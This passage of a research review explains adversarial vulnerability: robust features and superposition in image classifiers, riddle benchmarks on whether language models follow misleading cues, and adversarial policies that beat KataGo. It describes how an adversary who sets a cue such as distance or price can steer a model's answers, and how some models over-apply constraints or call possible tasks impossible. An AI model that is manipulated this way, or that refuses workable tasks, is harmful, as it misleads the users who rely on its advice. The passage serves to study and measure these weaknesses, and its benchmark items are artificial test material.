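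They also ran the reverse experiment, trying to remove the non-robust features from the training data. They started with a network that had been trained on attacks generated against it, a method called adversarial training. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the CIFAR-10 picture. The adjusted picture kept mostly the features that the robust network used. For comparison, they made another set of pictures the same way using an ordinary network.

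| How the network learned | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, change of 0.25 | Robust accuracy, change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

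The third network was trained without any attacks, yet it resisted nearly half of the smaller ones because of its training images. It was still much less robust than an adversarially trained network, especially against larger changes, so rebuilding the images probably removed only some of their non-robust features.

Non-robust features may also explain why one network's adversarial examples fool another. Two networks that learn from similar photographs will probably pick up similar cues, so an adversary who flips those cues fools both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

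### Other explanations

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the data, and their experiments count against several older theories. What the new networks learned helped them label fresh pictures, which is evidence against the theory that adversarial examples come from overfitting, where a network learns accidents of its training sample. Other researchers had proved that, for certain kinds of data, every possible classifier makes mistakes close to most inputs. This may ultimately limit robustness, but adversarial training works too well for it to be the full explanation. Goodfellow's account, that networks are vulnerable because they behave like weighted sums, is partly right. The resemblance helps an adversary find harmful changes, but it does not fully explain why they exist, because networks that behave less like weighted sums are no more robust.

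A newer explanation concerns how networks store what they learn. A layer of a network has a limited number of units, and it often has to represent more features than it has units. It does this by giving each feature a direction, which is a pattern of activity across many units, and by letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with every direction of length 1, a later layer that reads feature j gets

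aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) over all the other features i.

The second part is interference from other features that overlap with the target. It stays small in ordinary pictures because most features are absent, but an adversary can increase it by switching on many features slightly at once. If a hundred features each overlap with the target by 0.05, raising each one by 0.2 adds 1 to the reading, as much as the target feature itself would add.

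Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and are trained to recover them. When features were rarer, the networks packed more of them into the same space and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training made the networks store fewer features with less overlap. On ResNet-18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether robustness reduces superposition, and they estimated superposition from how well another program could reconstruct the network's activity. The reconstruction was better for robust versions, which suggests less superposition. They take seriously the idea that superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, but say they can't measure how much it contributes in real networks.

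In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built a small network to identify which of several classes had the most evidence. They could recompute the right answer after every attack, so they could exclude cases where the attack had changed the true label. When the network had one unit per class, none of their 1,000 attempts succeeded. When it had fewer units than classes, so that the classes' representations overlapped, attacks succeeded, and the changes lay close to the direction predicted from the overlaps.

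The same experiments suggest why attacks on one network can work on another. When the inputs rose and fell together in a fixed pattern, different training runs arranged the features almost identically, and 98% of attacks on one network worked on another. That share was only 5% when the inputs were unrelated, because the runs then arranged the features differently.

The evidence from photographs is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of a CIFAR-10 classifier and tested whether overlaps between classes predicted how attacks affected classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two units for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. It rose again to 0.79 when they removed the narrow layer and strongly applied a common training setting that keeps weights small. They conclude that superposition is enough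 to cause adversarial examples but is not necessary.

The linear model of Tsipras and colleagues supports the second half of that conclusion. It has a separate weight for every cue, so the cues don't overlap, yet small chosen changes still break it. The two accounts are fairly compatible, because a change that works through overlapping features can still carry information about the target class, but they suggest different repairs. If superposition is the main problem, a network with more capacity should be safer with little loss of accuracy. If the problem is mostly in the photographs, even a network with unlimited capacity will learn to use fragile cues until its training penalises them.

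### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training supplies that penalty. Write θ for the network's weights, L for its loss, x for a picture, y for its label and δ for an allowed change. The goal is

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

This is a min-max problem. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the worst-case loss W from the first section, where C(x) is the set of pictures within the allowed distance of x.

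Nobody can find the most harmful change exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it by taking small steps. In the version used by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, training works roughly as follows:

1. Add a small random change to a training picture.
2. For each of its 3,072 numbers, calculate which direction raises the loss, and move the number 2/255 that way.
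3. Pull back any number that is now more than 8/255 from its original value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. Adjust the weights to lower a loss that counts both the original and the altered picture, and go on to the next pictures.

The attack has to start again whenever the weights change, so each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

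The effect of adversarial training on ordinary accuracy depends on how much training data there is. Tsipras and colleagues found that it could improve ordinary accuracy when there were few training pictures, most clearly on handwritten digits, but reduced it with the full training sets. As with the simple and fitted forecasts in the previous section, ignoring information helps when data are scarce and reduces accuracy when they are plentiful.

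A network can also look robust only because the attack used to test it was weak. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks, and lowers a network's score when somebody finds a better attack. One published defence had a robust accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% after further attacks. Four others have robust accuracies below 2%.

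### How robust image classifiers are now

In April 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, was 73.71%, achieved by a network that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks that network first. A better network may exist that no one has submitted, but progress on the leaderboard has been slow.

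| CIFAR-10 network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leading network, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leading network trained on an extra 300 million artificial images. A version with an added filtering step at first seemed to do better, at 75.28%, but stronger attacks reduced that figure to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the leader on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.66% and ordinary accuracy of 75.22%.

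The table understates how much ordinary accuracy robust networks currently lose. It shows a gap of about one point, but the ordinary network in that comparison is much smaller than the robust one. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, which makes the gap about six points. *VanillaBench* (2026) is an attempt to measure this loss more carefully by comparing robust networks both with the most accurate ordinary networks and with ordinary networks of the same design.

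Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data to predict how much more computing power could improve robust accuracy. They expect accuracy to level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited training pictures, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their best network used a little over 10²¹ operations. The forecast assumes the methods they studied, so better methods could change it.

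A small study by the same team suggests that human accuracy on the attacked pictures is also about 90%. In roughly one picture in ten, the attack had changed the image so much that its original label no longer fitted, as with a horse that people no longer saw as a horse. A network could therefore get a perfect score only by giving some answers that people would reject, so the leading network's real shortfall is closer to 16 points than to 26.

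The comparison still favours people in one respect, because the volunteers saw pictures designed to fool the network. The attacks used the network's own weights to find its weak points. Nobody can calculate the most harmful change for a human brain in the same way, so we can't infer from the 90% figure how people would do against an adversary who could.

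## Testing whether a model follows a cue or the fact that should override it

People can find a cue that misleads a language model without analysing its weights. In February 2026, people began asking chat assistants a riddle in which a user wants to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Most assistants recommended walking because the distance is short, although he would then arrive without the car.

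On 13 February, 柯 (2026), in *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？*, reported on the Taiwanese news site ETtoday that a screenshot on X had already made the riddle famous. When a Taiwanese influencer tried it, ChatGPT recommended walking, while Gemini recommended driving and asked whether he meant to wash the car by telekinesis. Papers on the subject usually trace the riddle to a Mastodon post of 15 February, whose writer got the wrong answer from all four assistants he tried.

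A short distance is usually a good reason to walk. When the trip is to wash a car, the unstated fact that the car has to be at the car wash should override that cue.

Wunderlich put the riddle to 53 models for Opper, a company whose software connects customers to many AI models, and reported the results in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. On a single try, 11 models chose driving. When he asked each model ten more times, five chose driving every time and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people who had to pick one of the same two answers, 71.5% chose driving.

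IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* reports that some people blamed the riddle for being unclear. In the same article, Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, attributes most failures to small models and to models with their "thinking" mode switched off. Wunderlich's results only partly fit this explanation, since Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a lightweight model, was right all ten times, while Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice in ten.

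### Why a right answer is ambiguous

Perplexity's Sonar was one of the models that passed the single try. Its answer was that walking burns calories, growing food to replace them takes energy, and driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less. Its answers in the ten later tries repeated this argument but recommended walking every time.

A model's explanation rarely shows that a correct answer was lucky. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may recommend driving to a car wash because the car must be there, or because it recommends driving whatever the errand. They test this by removing the need for the car. A user who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, should walk. The model will change its answer if it takes the need for the car into account, but not if it always favours driving.

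They call the unstated requirement a constraint, and the option that respects it, here driving, the constraint-heavy choice. Let p_A be the probability that a model makes this choice when the constraint applies, and p_R the probability that it makes the same choice when the constraint is gone. Selectivity is the difference:

S = p_A − p_R.

A model that always gets both versions right has a selectivity of 1. A model that always recommends driving scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that flips a coin.

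In the largest controlled test, Claude Opus 4.6 made the constraint-heavy choice in 100% of cases where that choice was right and 18% of cases where it was wrong, so S = 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. For DeepSeek R1, S = 0.96 − 0.12 = 0.84. Claude would rank higher on an ordinary test, which includes only questions where the constraint applies, but DeepSeek ranks slightly higher on the paired test.

The average accuracy over both versions is (1 + S)/2, or 0.91 for Claude and 0.92 for DeepSeek. Ordinary accuracy exceeds this average by half the difference between the two error rates. Claude wrongly applied the constraint 18% of the time and never missed it, so its ordinary accuracy is 9 percentage points higher than its average.

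Selectivity weights both errors equally, though one is often worse than the other. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, but walking there to wash a car achieves nothing. Someone who wants advice about errands might reasonably prefer the less selective Claude. But selectivity is clearly the better measure of what a model's answers depend on.

In 2019 Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published HANS, a test for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models tended to answer yes when the two sentences shared most of their words. HANS included pairs for which that answer is wrong. For example, "the judge was thanked by the lawyer" shares nearly all its words with "the judge thanked the lawyer" but does not imply it. Models with high scores on ordinary tests did badly on these pairs. Other researchers soon began building test questions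 in pairs, with a small edit that changes the right answer. Li and colleagues apply this method to requirements that a question never mentions.

### Varying the distance

Li and colleagues first studied seven models with public weights, which let them calculate the exact probability of each answer. Their score is

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A positive score means walking is more likely than driving, and a score of 2.3 means it is ten times as likely. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models had positive scores on all six wordings of the riddle.

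The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, which does not require a car. If the need for the car decides the answer, the car-wash score should stay below zero at every distance. If it is only one influence among others, the car-wash curve should look like the coffee curve moved down by some amount δ:

s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) − δ.

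The results look much more like the second case. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B's score was 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. The need for the car lowered the score, but the model still favoured walking by more than a hundred to one. Among the distances tested, the model first favoured driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for coffee. All six failing models switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

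GPT-OSS-120B was the exception, favouring driving at every distance. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was only 0.9, while the other models scored between 4.6 and 26.7. The need for the car lowered its score by 2.5 on average, about as much as for two of the failing models. It answered correctly because its preference for walking was already weak. Its success also depended on the format, since it chose driving only once in ten tries when Wunderlich required a written reason with each answer.

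To show that the two curves have the same shape, Li and colleagues report a correlation of at least 0.80 for every model, both for the car wash and for similar riddles about a petrol station and a tyre shop. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate strongly. The gap between the curves is also not always constant. For Qwen3-8B, it was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged 4.9. The better evidence is that six car-wash curves start above zero and later cross it, which could not happen if the need for the car determined the answer.

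A constraint can still outweigh a cue across the whole range tested. In another experiment, the cue was the price at a cheaper shop that could not do the job. The scores again changed with this price, but five of six models chose the right shop at every price from $0 to $500.

### Which requirements models miss

The second test, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), covers more situations. It has 500 questions, which Li and colleagues put to 14 models ten times each. The misleading cue may be a short distance, a quick method, a low price or a name that sounds right. On the 142 basic questions where a constraint applies, the models averaged 84.2%, but their scores depended heavily on the type of constraint.

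| What the cue hides | Example | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An object must be present | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| A step or opening time matters | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| The place does not offer the service | A petrol station does not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| The method cannot do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A condition does not hold | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% |

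The first type was the hardest for 12 of the 14 models. Llama 4 Scout got only 29.4% of these questions right.

When the researchers removed the constraint from the questions, mean accuracy fell to 73.9%. This suggests that some of the right answers on the original questions came from a general preference for the cautious option, but HOB can't establish this because the rewrites changed too much else. Of the 100 rewrites the researchers checked, only 4 met the standard they later set for a matched pair.

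Grading errors can also make a model look overcautious when it is not. HOB uses a language model to mark the answers and tells it which constraint each question is about. In a separate check, Li and colleagues removed the constraint from some questions but still described it to a different grader, GPT-5.4, which then marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Without the description, its marks agreed in all 480 cases with those of a simple program that read off the chosen option.

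### A hundred matched pairs

The third test, CORE-100, avoids most of these problems. It has 100 pairs of questions, and in each pair, changing a few words removes the constraint. In one pair, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. The goal and the two options stay the same. The model must pick one of the options, so the researchers need no grader.

The researchers began with 141 candidate pairs and had five people judge each version. They kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the answer to each version and the edit reversed that answer. In July 2026 they asked each of ten models every question seven times. The last column of the table gives p_A for the 16 pairs in which an object must be present.

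| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | p_A, object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
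| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | not reported |

Every model applied an absent constraint more often than it missed a real one. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, and the difference was smaller than the margin of error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the human figure is also too high, because they used the same ratings to choose which pairs to keep.

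Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem. That seems right for GPT-5.4, which chose correctly less than half the time when an object had to be present. The conclusion is too strong for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made no such mistakes and erred almost entirely in the other direction.

By July the riddle had been famous for five months, so some models may have learned its answer from the internet. A model that had memorised "drive" would have a higher p_A but might well have a lower p_R, so selectivity would partly correct for memorisation. Memorisation could also explain the result in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, in which the newer Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving and gave the right reason. The poll has only one answer from that model and no gift-card version for comparison.

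### Tests that contain only traps

Two other collections from 2026 cover much more than car washes but have no matched pairs. Tang (2026) wrote 100 brainteasers of 20 kinds for *BrainBench* and tested eight Claude and GPT models on them. One brainteaser asks whether to search the web or phone the provider when the internet connection is down. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3%, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Questions with a hidden physical requirement, such as returning a rental car across the street, were one of the two hardest kinds, with an average score of 40%.

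Extended thinking raised the scores of the two models that Tang tested with and without it by only about three points each, and it lowered their scores on some kinds of question. This is further reason to doubt that it solves the problem. The results for each kind of question are rough because there are only five questions of each kind. Tang also describes ten runs per question but 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs per question.

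In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test called SaliTrap, with 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out. In one, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, and the user asks how many trips it will take and what they will cost. In another, a shopper plans to pay a supermarket with tokens from an amusement park. A model succeeds only if it identifies the problem and declines to do the calculation.

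Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. Wu and colleagues had a program rewrite the requests until strong models failed on them, using models that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. These scores therefore do not estimate how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

In 44% of its responses, GLM-5.1 recognised the problem early but went on with the calculation anyway. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked again, either warning that the task contained a trap or asking only whether the impossible step was possible. The models then gave a satisfactory answer more than 90% of the time. The researchers infer that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. The experiment supports this only modestly, because they retested only cases in which the model had already recognised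 the problem. It provides little evidence about responses that never mentioned the problem, which made up more than half the total for five of the 12 models.

### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

If models have learned that a car wash needs a car, a better prompt might be enough to get the right answer. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the riddle 20 times under each of several prompts. With no extra instructions, it never chose driving. With instructions to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order, it chose driving 17 times. Details about the user's car and where it was parked led to only 6 right answers.

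Jo attributes the improvement to the "task" step. In all 17 correct responses, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it described the task as getting the person there. Writing down the goal apparently puts the unstated requirement in the text the model uses for its answer.

The improvement mostly disappeared when Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, put the same four steps into the much longer prompt of an interview-coaching product. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 with the short prompt, but only 0 or 6 times out of 20 with the long one, depending on the user profile. The long prompt contained instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to answer before it reasoned. One response began by recommending walking and then correctly explained why the car had to be there.

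Jo never tested a version where walking was right, so the successful prompt may simply have made the model favour driving. Li and colleagues checked for this by trying three general prompts on four models with CORE-100. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity. Instructions to break the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04.

A fourth prompt told models to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing. It left DeepSeek R1's p_A almost unchanged but raised its p_R by 0.31. This cut its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, a drop that a test made only of traps would not have detected.

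The same weakness affects the most impressive gains in the SaliTrap study. An instruction to check first whether the task was possible raised GLM-5.1's score from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. But a model that called every task impossible would score 100%. To rule out that the gains came from calling more tasks impossible regardless of the facts, the test would need versions of the same requests that can be carried out, such as carrying the sand in a bucket.

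On HOB, telling models to list the necessary conditions raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%, and Llama 4 Scout's share from 51.2% to 57.8%. Llama's overall gain came from questions where the constraint did not apply. Its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on questions where the constraint applied.

Pairing explains the other case less well. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of HOB question, by 10.6 points when the constraint applied and 12.1 when it did not, yet the same prompt reduced its selectivity on CORE-100 by 0.04. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the two tests differ in several ways and say they can't single out one cause. The answer format may be part of it. CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line of the reply, which makes it hard for a model to list the conditions before choosing. DeepSeek R1, which works through a problem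 before replying, showed both the largest gain and the largest loss. The prompts may therefore be somewhat more useful than CORE-100 suggests, but nobody has yet shown a large improvement on matched pairs.

### What control of the cue is worth

Li and colleagues' tests involved no adversary, but they show what an adversary could gain by controlling the cue. Nineteen of the HOB scenarios come in three versions, with a strong, medium or weak cue. In the car-wash scenario, the distance is 50 metres in the strong version, a ten-minute walk in the medium one and about two miles in the weak one. Driving is the right answer in all three. Mean accuracy fell from 84.3% with the weak cue to 76.1% with the medium one and 70.0% with the strong one.

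If the strength varied at random, the models would average 76.8%. An adversary who always chose the strong version would lower this to 70.0%, and one who chose the most harmful version for each model and scenario might lower it slightly further. A seven-point drop is small compared with those seen in image classifiers, but the adversary needs no access to the model and only has to change a few words. For the six open-weight models that failed the riddle, changing only the distance could switch the answer from one option to the other.

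Part of this pattern is unsurprising. At two miles most people would drive even for a cup of coffee, so the cue (distance) and the constraint (the need for the car) point to the same answer. But when a model's answer depends on distance, whoever sets the distance has some control over the answer. A model that relied on the need for the car would answer the same at every distance, so an adversary would gain nothing by changing it.

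Wu and colleagues similarly found that models avoided the trap less often when a request contained more irrelevant numbers. They compared different requests instead of adding numbers to the same one, so other differences between the requests may explain some of the trend.

The person who sets the cue is often trying to sell something. Li and colleagues mention a nearby pharmacy that cannot fill the prescription. Its owner could truthfully describe it as two minutes away. A nudge, which changes how options are presented but not the options themselves, can make the same cue more prominent. The price experiment shows the limits of this, since most of those models did not overlook the fact that the cheap shop could not do the job, however large the discount.

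Adversaries can also exploit the opposite error. On CORE-100, models made the constraint-heavy choice in 12% to 39% of cases where it was unnecessary. A van rental firm, for example, could profit from a model that recommends renting a van to move a lamp.

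## Opponents trained to beat a fixed policy

In 2022, researchers trained an opponent that almost always beat the strongest publicly available Go program, even though the program was stronger than any human player and the opponent loses to amateurs. The opponent could only make legal moves while the program tried to win, so it had less control over what the program faced than an adversary who can change the distance in a riddle by typing a different number.

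### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Write u(π, σ) for the average payoff to a player who uses policy π against an opponent who uses policy σ. The value of the game, v, is the highest average payoff that any policy can guarantee against every opponent. The exploitability of π is the difference between this value and what π earns against its worst opponent:

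e(π) = v − min over σ of u(π, σ).

If a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the value of the game is 0, because a player who picks each move a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. A player could instead pick rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average gain |
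|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Paper | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

The best reply is to play paper every time, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who always picks rock has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible.

Good results against ordinary opponents do not limit how exploitable a policy can be. Suppose the members of a club pick scissors half the time, and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. Against them, the player who favours rock gains about 0.06 per round, while the one who always picks rock gains 0.25, the most anyone can gain. The player who always picks rock is also the most exploitable, because an opponent who always picks paper would beat her every round, and such an opponent may never have visited the club.

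Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can calculate a Go program's exploitability exactly, but any opponent that beats the program gives a lower bound. Suppose a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1, and the players take each colour equally often. Two perfect players would then average 0. An opponent that wins 97% of games averages 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 per game, so the program's exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

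An adversarial policy is a player trained to beat one particular opponent using only the moves open to any player. Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019 with simulated humanoid robots that competed against each other. The adversary could often win by causing small changes in its opponent's behavior. The robots performed below human level, so it remained possible that only weak players could be exploited this way.

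### How the attack on KataGo worked

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked a much stronger player, David Wu's open-source Go program KataGo. Given a position, KataGo's neural network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. The program can pick a move from these probabilities alone, or it can first search through possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much it searches. Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that with more than 128 visits per move, it is better than any human.

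KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it only faced opponents that played like KataGo. This may have limited its robustness, even though every weakness gave its opponent a chance to win and idealised forms of self-play converge on a Nash equilibrium, whose exploitability is zero.

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position and see its output, but did not use its weights. KataGo's policy stayed fixed while they trained against it. They started with a small, untrained network and rewarded it for winning, regardless of the margin. They trained it only on its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

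The main innovation was the adversary's search, which chose KataGo's moves by running KataGo's network and sampling from its move probabilities. An ordinary search chooses good moves for both players, so it would reject any trap that a good player could escape, even if KataGo would fall into it. For the adversary's own turns, the new search favoured moves that had led to good results so far, while trying some that it had rarely explored.

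This search assumes KataGo never looks ahead. Running KataGo's full search at each of its turns is more accurate but multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. The simpler version worked well enough, though the adversary sometimes delayed a winning capture because the search wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend.

The adversary would have learned little from losing every game, so it first played early versions of KataGo without search. Once it won more than a set share of games, usually half or three quarters, it moved on to a stronger version or one that searched more.

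### Winning by passing

Understanding the attacks requires only a few rules of Go. Players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Players may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player scores one point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround, and White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second.

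When people finish a game, they usually agree on which stones could not survive and remove them before counting. The computer rules used here omit this step. With few exceptions, a stone still on the board counts as alive, and an empty area that borders both colours belongs to neither player.

The first adversary exploited this difference. It secured one corner and scattered stones around the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. A person would treat the scattered stones as dead, but under the computer rules KataGo had to capture them before it could score the area around them. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the adversary then passed and won on the points in its corner.

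The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, KataGo predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move from losing by about 86.

Some people suspected that KataGo was only following human custom. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its options for more human-like play, and that it had trained under these rules. However, the adversary won only 15% of games when KataGo used eight visits per move, and could not exploit it at 32 or more.

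The researchers then added a rule to KataGo's code that prevented it from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary lost every game against this version, but the rule created a new weakness. In a standoff called a seki, whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs and beat the modified program, which could not pass.

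### The cyclic attack

The researchers repeated the training against the version with the passing rule, and the new adversary found a different and much stronger attack:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks doomed.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's surrounding stones join up in a loop.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the loop from the outside.
4. The adversary fills the loop's last liberties and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

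In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary began preparing the small group at move 20 and surrounding the loop at move 74. KataGo could have saved its stones with a simple move at any time before move 189. The expert thought someone who had played for only a few months might have found the right move. In many games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% until just before the capture.

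The attack also worked against the original KataGo, without the passing rule. The adversary itself always used 600 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo but does not fully protect it from adversaries. In each of ten games that KataGo lost to an earlier adversary, which had trained only against light search, the expert found the last position from which KataGo could have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions at 1,600 visits, but a winning move in eight of them at 500,000. In five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, KataGo did not find a winning move even with a billion. Ten million visits already take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

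The adversary apparently learned to defeat deeper search by setting its traps earlier, which meant KataGo had to search further ahead to detect them. When KataGo searched with 10 million visits, it made its fatal mistake about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games with less search.

Training this adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, a graphics processor then common in research. That is about 14% of the compute the researchers estimate was used to train KataGo itself. A version trained with about half as much compute as the final adversary already won 94% of games against KataGo with the passing rule at 4,096 visits.

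The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. It played over 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and ranked at about novice level. A member of the team who was new to Go also beat it. As in rock-paper-scissors, there is a cycle: novices can beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats novices. This is good evidence that the adversary found a particular weakness in KataGo rather than becoming a better player.

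### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that play above human level. These rates are low, but a novice should win almost none. The adversary was also still predicting KataGo's moves, so it constantly mispredicted its opponent's.

A person adapted the attack much better. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the cyclic attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked program on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would normally be almost certain to win. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players later used the attack against several more programs.

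Pelrine used a general plan and adjusted it as each game went on, so the attack does not depend on an exact arrangement of stones the way an adversarial image depends on exact pixel values.

### What goes wrong inside the network

Wu suspects that KataGo counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a loop, the information would come back to where it started and the network would count the same liberties again, so a nearly surrounded loop would look very safe. If he is right, KataGo learned a rule for judging groups that works well in ordinary games, where loops are rare, but fails when an adversary builds one on purpose.

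To look for the error, the researchers compared pairs of nearly identical positions. KataGo's stones formed a complete loop in one position and a broken loop in the other. The one or two stones that differed had little or no effect on the score, the safety of any group or the best next move, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

The difference was clearest in layer 26 of a network with about 40 layers. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Breaking the loop changed the numbers across the whole board in two or three channels. The same channels changed after KataGo trained on looped positions. Moving the stone had no such effect when the loop was already broken.

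This makes it fairly likely that these channels respond to loops, but it does not confirm Wu's explanation. Training on loops also changed the network noticeably from about layer 21, so the error may begin there and only become obvious in layer 26.

### Three attempts at a defence

The most natural fix is to train KataGo on the positions it gets wrong. In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its games started from looped positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 when KataGo searched. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, again by capturing loops.

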